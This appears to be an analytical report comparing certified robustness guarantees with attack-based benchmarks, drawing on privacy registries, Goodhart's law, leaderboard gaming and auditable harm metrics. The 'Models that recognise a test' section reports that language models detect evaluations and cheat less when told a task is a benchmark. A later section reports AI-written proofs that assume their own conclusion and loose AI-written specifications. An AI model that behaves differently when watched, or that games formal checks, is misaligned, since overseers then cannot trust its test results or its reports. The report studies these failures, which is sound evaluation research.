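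Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, built a version of such a registry with 21 deployments and watched 16 practitioners use it. The registry's lowest tier requires only basic information, so a company can have an entry without disclosing ε. The next tier adds ε and the privacy unit, and the highest adds the method used to total privacy losses, the software and the reasons for each choice.

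Several participants said they would use other organisations' epsilon values when choosing their own. One would aim for the best 5% or 10%, if the data remained accurate enough, but warned against rankings because organisations with weak values might then stay out. Others worried that companies would copy poor choices because they were popular, or that regulators could use a disclosure against the company that made it.

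Several practitioners also thought less of entries with little information, even though they knew that the tiers measured openness and not quality. One assumed that any missing detail concealed a worse decision. Voluntary disclosure works as Grossman and Milgrom described only if buyers interpret missing information this way. But most of these participants were experts with doctorates, and an ordinary customer may not notice that ε is missing.

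### NIST's guidelines for evaluating a guarantee

NIST published the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues) in March 2025. In its announcement, NIST gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that nobody can re-identify a person in a database. The guidelines are meant to help organisations assess such claims.

NIST's draft guidance on differential privacy arranges the things to consider in a pyramid with ε at the top. According to Nextgov's *NIST issues guidance on a mathematical approach to data privacy* (2023), the middle level covers algorithms and their correctness. The base covers data collection, security, access controls and whom the system has to trust. A weakness lower down can undo the protection that ε describes. For instance, a small ε for published statistics is no help if an intruder can copy the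 original data.

A buyer can turn the pyramid into questions for a vendor and ask similar ones about a robustness certificate.

| Level | Questions about privacy | Questions about certified robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Top | What are ε and δ? Do they protect a person, a day or an event, and what is the total over a year? | What is the certified radius? In which norm, for what kind of input, and with what chance of error? |
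| Middle | Which algorithm and software does the product use, and who has audited them? | Which verifier and certification budget did the vendor use, and who has rechecked the proofs? |
| Base | Who can see the original data, and what else does the company collect? | What can an attacker change outside the threat model, and does the customer run the certified version? |

Nanayakkara and colleagues note that there is little consensus on suitable values of ε. In *Differential privacy at the end of the rainbow*, Paul Francis of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems reports that theorists generally consider values below 0.1 very safe and values below 1 probably acceptable. Many deployments on Desfontaines' list use values above 1.

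### Whether disclosure has changed the values

Public pressure probably helped get Apple to publish its epsilon values, given how soon its article followed the 2017 study. There is no sign that the pressure made Apple choose smaller values.

Some other organisations have strengthened their guarantees. Privacy loss can also be measured on a scale called ρ, where smaller is again better. Google's recent next-word prediction models for its phone keyboard have a ρ between 0.014 and 0.15, compared with 0.25 to 1.86 for some other models. Wikipedia's page-view statistics now protect all of a user's page views in a day instead of only 30. Microsoft appears to have a standard of ε = 4 per user over six months for machine learning. But no known study separates the effect of disclosure from the effect of better algorithms, and Desfontaines' main list includes only projects that published their values.

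Companies also have a reason to keep ε large, because a larger ε means less noise and more accurate data. When Apple wanted to learn about photos of popular places, its usual method needed so much noise that it could detect only the strongest patterns. Apple then combined encrypted reports from many devices, which let it add less noise to each one. Robustness vendors face a similar conflict, because certified training lowers ordinary accuracy. Publishing certified radii may therefore do little to increase them unless customers accept that loss or researchers find ways to reduce it.

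Google has described the ε of one Android feature only as "in the hundreds", without giving the privacy unit. A register that relies on voluntary disclosure can't require Google to say more, but a buyer awarding a contract can reject any bid that leaves out the certified radius, the threat model or the certification budget.

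## Verified scores and empirical benchmarks compared

In one respect, a proved score resists gaming better than one based on attacks, because a proof prevents the seller from exaggerating how well the model withstands the changes the threat model covers. The seller can still choose a threat model that leaves out the attacks its customers will face.

### Two parts of an overclaim

Let R be the reported score and T the model's true robust accuracy over the stated set of changes. Let W be the share of inputs that the product would classify correctly in use, whatever real attackers did. The score then overstates the customer's protection by

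R − W = (R − T) + (T − W)

R − T is the measurement error. T − W is the specification gap, the difference between the property the evaluator measured or proved and the safety the buyer wants.

Certified accuracy from a sound certificate is a lower bound on T, so its measurement error is zero or negative. Attacks can miss adversarial examples, so the error in an attack-based score is zero or positive. The specification gap is the same for both because it doesn't depend on how T is measured.

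Two CIFAR-10 networks from the introduction show how much the measurement error can vary. One was trained to be provably robust and had a certified accuracy of about 64%. Its error lies between −3.3 points and zero. The other withstood attack on about 72% of images but had almost no certificates. Its error may be only a few points, but nobody can prove it is less than 72 points.

The table rounds those two reported scores and adds invented values for T and W. In this hypothetical, both vendors then spend a year competing on their scores.

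| Product | R | T | W | Measurement error | Specification gap | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, at first | 64 | 66 | 41 | −2 | 25 | 23 |
| Attack-tested, at first | 72 | 69 | 46 | 3 | 23 | 26 |
| Certified, a year later | 70 | 71 | 38 | −1 | 33 | 32 |
| Attack-tested, a year later | 85 | 69 | 46 | 16 | 23 | 39 |

The certified vendor trained its network harder for the stated changes and neglected everything else. Its proofs are all valid, but its overclaim grew by nine points, eight of which came from the specification gap. The other vendor made the attack fail more often, and its overclaim grew by 13 points, all from measurement error.

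The attack-based score is now less accurate than the certified score, but the product behind it is no worse than before, while the certified product has become less safe. A proof that rules out an easy way to cheat could push vendors towards one that does customers more harm. Vendors with attack-based scores can cheat in both ways.

The specification gap can also be negative. Proofs assume an attacker who always finds the worst change in the set. If real attackers can't see the network's weights and give up after a few tries, W may be higher than T, in which case the certified score understates the protection. If the verifier is unsound, or the vendor ships a different network, the measurement error can be positive despite the certificate.

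### Four forms of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure and a goal can diverge. In the simplest, called regressional, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so choosing the highest score also tends to choose a large error.

Suppose bidders' true robust accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the score adds independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points. If both follow bell curves, a bidder that scores 10 points above average is only about 8 points better than average, because true differences account for 36/(36 + 9), or 80%, of the variance in scores. Manheim and Garrabrant note that no inexact measure can avoid this overstatement.

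An incomplete verifier can also lower certified accuracy by failing to prove that some robust inputs are robust. This error can't make the winner's score too high, but it can make the wrong network win, since the top scorer is likely to be easier to verify than its rivals as well as more robust.

In the extremal form, very high scores occur only under conditions where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. In the causal form, the buyer or regulator does something that changes the measure without changing the goal. In the adversarial form, someone else with different aims reacts to the measure.

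| Form | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The winner is partly the network that is easiest to verify. | The winner is partly the network on which the attack happened to work badly. |
| Extremal | At a large enough radius, the ball contains images that people read as something else. | An attack that exposes most weaknesses in ordinary networks misses them in networks with unusual designs. |
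| Causal | A buyer pays for more verification time, and scores rise although the networks are the same. | A buyer cuts the attack from 200 steps to 20 to save money, and scores rise although the networks are the same. |
| Adversarial | A seller picks a narrow threat model, and attackers work outside it. | A seller hides weaknesses from the attack, and attackers use a better one. |

Although the two causal entries look alike, more verification time brings a certified score closer to the truth, while a shorter attack moves an attack-based score further from it. A sound proof also rules out the seller's trick in the last column, at least within the stated set, but it doesn't correct a radius that is too large or a threat model that is too narrow.

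### How far the goal can fall

Goodhart's law doesn't specify how bad the result will be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which raising the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur.

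In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error, and allow ξ to depend on G. They examine how G behaves in cases where M exceeds a threshold m, as m rises, and add a benign form of the law.

| Outcome | What happens as m rises |
|---|---|
| No failure | M stays correlated with G, and G approaches its maximum. |
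| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but G still approaches its maximum. |
| Weak | The average of G stays below some level short of its maximum. |
| Strong | The average of G falls towards its minimum. |

If G and ξ both follow bell curves and G varies more than ξ, the failure is benign. For large m, the average of G is about

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × m

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, the goal rises by 0.8 for each point on the threshold. A buyer could safely keep raising the pass mark, even though scores would become almost useless for telling the best products apart.

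In their example of strong failure, the error is heavy-tailed, so very large errors are rare but not negligible, and the largest tend to occur where the goal G is low. The average of G is then about (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error, m is the threshold, and b now sets how heavy the tail is. With η = 1 and b = 3, raising the threshold from 10 to 100 cuts the average from 0.01 to 0.0001. Nearly every case that passes has a very large error and almost none of what the buyer wanted.

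A sound certificate rules out large positive measurement errors, which are one possible cause of weak or strong failure, but large specification gaps can still occur. The theorems concern quantities that can grow without limit, so they apply only loosely to certified accuracy, which stops at 100%. They fit the average certified radius (ACR) better. A constant classifier can increase its ACR indefinitely without becoming more accurate, which is weak failure. The digit classifiers that agreed with people less often as the training radius grew are closer to strong failure.

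Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) come close to isolating the specification gap in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, to pursue a substitute for the true reward. A computer can calculate the substitute reward almost exactly in such environments, so measurement error played almost no part. Even so, in 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as training put more weight on the substitute.

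That share depends on how closely the substitutes resembled the true reward, so it isn't an estimate for commercial products. In one small case examined closely, the drop appeared only when the two rewards differed by more than a critical amount. An exact metric therefore won't necessarily fail, and a threat model close to what customers face reduces the risk.

### The record of attack-based scores

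Attack-based robustness scores have a poor record, but the failed defences of 2018 and Croce and Hein's retests in 2020 changed how researchers test. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks, became a standard first test for new defences.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard started in 2020, runs AutoAttack on submitted image classifiers. It excludes designs on which AutoAttack is unreliable, such as defences that add random noise, and it lowers a model's score if someone finds a stronger attack. This makes large measurement errors much less likely, but the score is still an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy. The main rankings also use l∞ and l2 balls, so they have the same specification gap as certified rankings over those balls.

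When more money is at stake, as on leaderboards for language models, companies may report only their best results. On Chatbot Arena, users compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues analysed two million of these votes in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) and found that the organisers let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

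To measure the advantage, they entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so luck can explain the difference. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score a little over 20 points too high. Real candidates also differ in quality, which increases the gain from picking the best. Two versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097.

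Deterministic certificates largely prevent this kind of gain. A vendor that submits the same network 27 times will get practically the same proofs each time. It could train 27 networks instead, but if their certified accuracy has a standard deviation of half a point, the best will be only about one point above average. Every certificate in its score will be valid, though part of its lead may disappear on new images.

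Certificates do not prevent vendors from training for the test. Companies whose models appear often on Chatbot Arena collect more of its users' prompts. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in one model's final training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A vendor that trains for one norm and radius likewise gets a real but narrow improvement.

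### Models that recognise a test

Attack-based scores rely on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does for customers, which has become doubtful for language models. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts from tests and real use, and asked each model which ones came from tests.

The models' answers scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Given one transcript from a test and one that isn't, the best model would therefore rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. Each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

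These results show that models can tell tests from real use when asked, but not that they behave differently as a result. A small experiment on Anthropic's Fable models suggests that some do. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the models a task that tempted them to take an improper shortcut, then repeated it with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work was done in a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

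Training against bad behaviour may make the problem worse. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites OpenAI work in which such training reduced the covert behaviour that testers observed but also made the models more aware of their situation. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

A verifier avoids part of this problem because it analyses every input in the stated set instead of testing the model on a few. If the certificate is sound, the model can't behave differently on the untested inputs in that set.

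Every input in a certified set may look like a test. Suppose an evaluator proves that a chatbot refuses a dangerous request from a well-known benchmark, along with every version of it that differs by up to two tokens. The chatbot might still comply when the same request arrives in the middle of a long email exchange, so the customer would be at risk even though the certificate was correct. An evaluator can reduce this risk by choosing the starting inputs from records of real use.

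### What only testing can cover

Testers can run an attack on a model of any size, as long as they can query it. Many language models are far larger than any network in the 2026 verifier competition, and certificates for language models usually cover changes to only a few tokens. A buyer who accepted only verified scores would have to exclude most products on the market or learn very little about them.

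Evaluators can't prove that a system avoids a harm until someone has defined that harm mathematically. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) quotes the data scientist Chris Wiggins, who argues that nobody can know in advance everything that users will experience, or which metrics would capture it. The paper recommends combining several metrics with users' accounts and involving the people the system affects most. A nurse who uses a diagnostic system every day may notice a failure that neither the vendor nor the hospital had thought to specify.

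One of their examples, from English hospitals in the 2000s, shows what such accounts can add. The government set a target for waiting times in emergency departments. Official figures showed that staff saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of surveyed patients reported waiting less than that. If the survey was accurate, the difference was measurement error, which a trustworthy clock would have removed. Some hospitals also put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds, which such a clock would not have exposed because the problem was the definition of a bed.

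### A score that limits harm under every strategy

A guarantee based on some metrics can hold even when a company does its best to game them. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) work out the conditions for one case, where a regulator audits the posts a platform recommends to children. Software scores each post's harm from 0 to 1, and the platform passes if the average score of its recommendations stays within a limit, here 0.20.

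The platform can often show the same content in several ways by changing a caption, a thumbnail or a few words. If one version scores lower than another, the platform can recommend that version and improve its result without protecting anyone.

Let H be the share of recommendations that are harmful and M the average score. The metric certifies harm if there are fixed numbers γ (gamma) and β (beta) such that

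H ≤ γM + β

for every strategy, meaning every possible mix of posts and versions. The condition is empty without limits on the two numbers, since β = 1 always satisfies it. Burnat and Davidson therefore require the auditor to publish a minimum score for harmful content before the platform acts, and count the certificate as useful only if it limits H to less than 1.

The proposed repair groups equivalent versions into classes and gives every version the highest score in its class. In the main example, one of the three harmful classes has an original version that scores 0.85 and an altered one that scores 0.10. Under the new rule, both score 0.85. The other two classes score 0.95 and 0.90.

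Every harmful recommendation now contributes at least 0.85 to the total, so M is at least 0.85 × H, whatever the platform does. A platform that passes with M at 0.20 can therefore have H no higher than 0.20/0.85, or about 0.235. If each version keeps its own score, the lowest harmful score is 0.10, and the same calculation gives a ceiling of 2.0, which is useless because H is a share and cannot exceed 1.

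| How the auditor scores a version | Lowest score for harmful content | Certified ceiling on H | H when the platform maximises its own benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| By itself | 0.10 | 2.0 | 1.000 |
| Average of its class | 0.475 | 0.421 | 0.146 |
| Highest in its class | 0.85 | 0.235 | 0.074 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which each post has a set value to the platform. When each version has its own score, the platform passes the audit while recommending only harmful posts. Under the worst-case rule, it does best by mixing harmless posts that score 0.14 with harmful ones that score 0.95. An average of 0.20 allows only 7.4% harmful posts, because 0.074 × 0.95 + 0.926 × 0.14 is about 0.20. The actual harm is below the ceiling because harmless posts also count toward the limit. The platform's benefit falls from 0.820 to 0.672, so it has a reason to oppose the rule.

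Burnat and Davidson also prove that no rule that raises scores less than this one can equalize scores within each class without lowering any version's score. The common score must be at least as high as every member's original score, so it can't be lower than the highest of them.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Every version in a class is equally harmful, and the auditor has labelled the class correctly.
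- The software gives at least one version in every harmful class a high score. If the best it manages for some class is 0.05, the ceiling rises to 4.
- The platform can't invent versions outside the published list.
- Nobody bargains over the classes or the limit, and the auditor's data are complete.

The auditor can account for labelling errors by adding their maximum effect to the ceiling in the inequality. With a minimum harmful score of 0.90 and an error of up to 18% on each version, the ceiling rises from 0.222 to 0.402. An average error rate isn't enough, because if the auditor has mislabelled one harmful version in a hundred as harmless, the platform could choose to recommend only that version.

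How the auditor draws the classes matters just as much. When Burnat and Davidson applied a stricter standard of equivalence to a smaller example, a harmful class split in two, and the altered version kept its own score of 0.10. The ceiling at a limit of 0.20 would then be 2.0 again. All their tests use invented scores and benefits, even the one with sentences from a real hate-speech dataset, so they show that the method works as designed but not how a real platform would fare.

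Certified accuracy already uses the worst case in the same way. The ball around an image corresponds to a class of equivalent posts, and an image counts only if the model gets every version in the ball right. Rearranging the two parts of the overclaim gives an inequality of the same form for failures in use:

1 − W ≤ (1 − R) + (T − W)

Here γ is 1, the measured harm is the share of images without a certificate, and β must be at least as large as the specification gap. The certified product in the first table started with a score of 64% and a gap of 25 points, so its failure rate in use could be at most 36% + 25%, or 61%. The actual rate was 59%. The vendor can prove the 36%, but proving the 25% would require a complete description of what real attackers might do. Without some limit on the gap, the score guarantees nothing about failures in use.

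### Valid proofs of weak specifications

AI models can now write software along with a proof that it is correct, and they often write the specification too. A proof checker can confirm that the software meets the specification, but not that the specification describes what the software should do.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *VerusEval* using Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. They had five language models produce 13,716 files, each containing a program, a specification and a proof, for 762 programming tasks. One task was to return the shortest list in a collection. The AI-written specification required the result to be as short as the shortest list, but not to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], a program that returned [9] would have met the specification.

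The researchers ran three further checks on the files that Verus accepted. They looked for specifications that any program would satisfy, tried concrete examples of right and wrong behaviour, and compared each specification with a reference version. Only 42.3% of the accepted files completed all three checks without a flag.

The other 57.7% are not all defective. A flag can mean only that Verus failed to prove two specifications equivalent, and they may still be equivalent. The concrete examples, which provide firmer evidence, rejected 23.6% of the accepted files. But the examples also miss some defects, since of the specifications that passed them, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference.

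Wang and colleagues compared models and ways of using them, and found that a higher acceptance rate did not consistently go with more correct specifications. A ranking by the share of accepted proofs could therefore favour a model that writes looser specifications. The researchers also picked out 61 reference specifications for closer review and judged 36 possibly defective. When they repaired one by adding a missing guarantee, 10 of the 11 files that had failed against it turned out to be equivalent.

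Other studies show the same weakness. *VERINA* (2025) shows a specification by OpenAI's o4-mini that is incorrect when the input n is zero. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) describes a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, in which the model added the conclusion as an assumption. Lean accepted the proof because any statement follows from itself. The study compares two procedures, one in which a model writes the statement and the proof together, and one in which the statement is fixed before the proof begins. The second resembles a buyer fixing the threat model before vendors submit bids.

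This evidence shows that proofs can pass every formal check and still guarantee less than their users expect, even when nobody is competing for a contract. None of it concerns robustness certificates directly.

### Where each kind of score is strongest

Proofs are most valuable when a buyer can describe the danger precisely and will keep the product for years. As attacks and verifiers improve, a fixed network's attack-based score can only fall and its certified accuracy can only rise. A sound certificate guarantees a minimum accuracy against known changes to an input even if attackers later gain much better tools, and no amount of testing can provide that guarantee.

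The main arguments for testing are the specification gap and the accuracy lost in making a network provable. In the introduction's CIFAR-10 comparison, ordinary accuracy was about 79% for the certified network and 91% for the standard one. If attackers always defeat the standard network and alter images only within the certified set, the certified network gives more correct answers only when they alter more than about 16% of the images. A buyer who expects fewer attacks, and for whom a mistake under attack is no worse than any other, would do better with the standard network, even though that network would come last in a certified ranking.

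For most other purchases, a buyer could ask for both kinds of evidence. Attacks within the certified set test the verifier, and attacks outside it show how large the specification gap may be. If a product has a certified accuracy of 64% but withstands 43% of a realistic set of outside attacks, its score overstates the customer's protection by at least 21 points, apart from sampling error. The overstatement may be larger because the testers may have missed the best attack.

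The buyer should keep the outside attacks secret until the bids are in, and should set a separate minimum for each result instead of averaging the two into one score. With an equal average, a vendor could offset a ten-point loss on outside attacks with a ten-point gain in certified accuracy, which is the trade that a narrow score already encourages.
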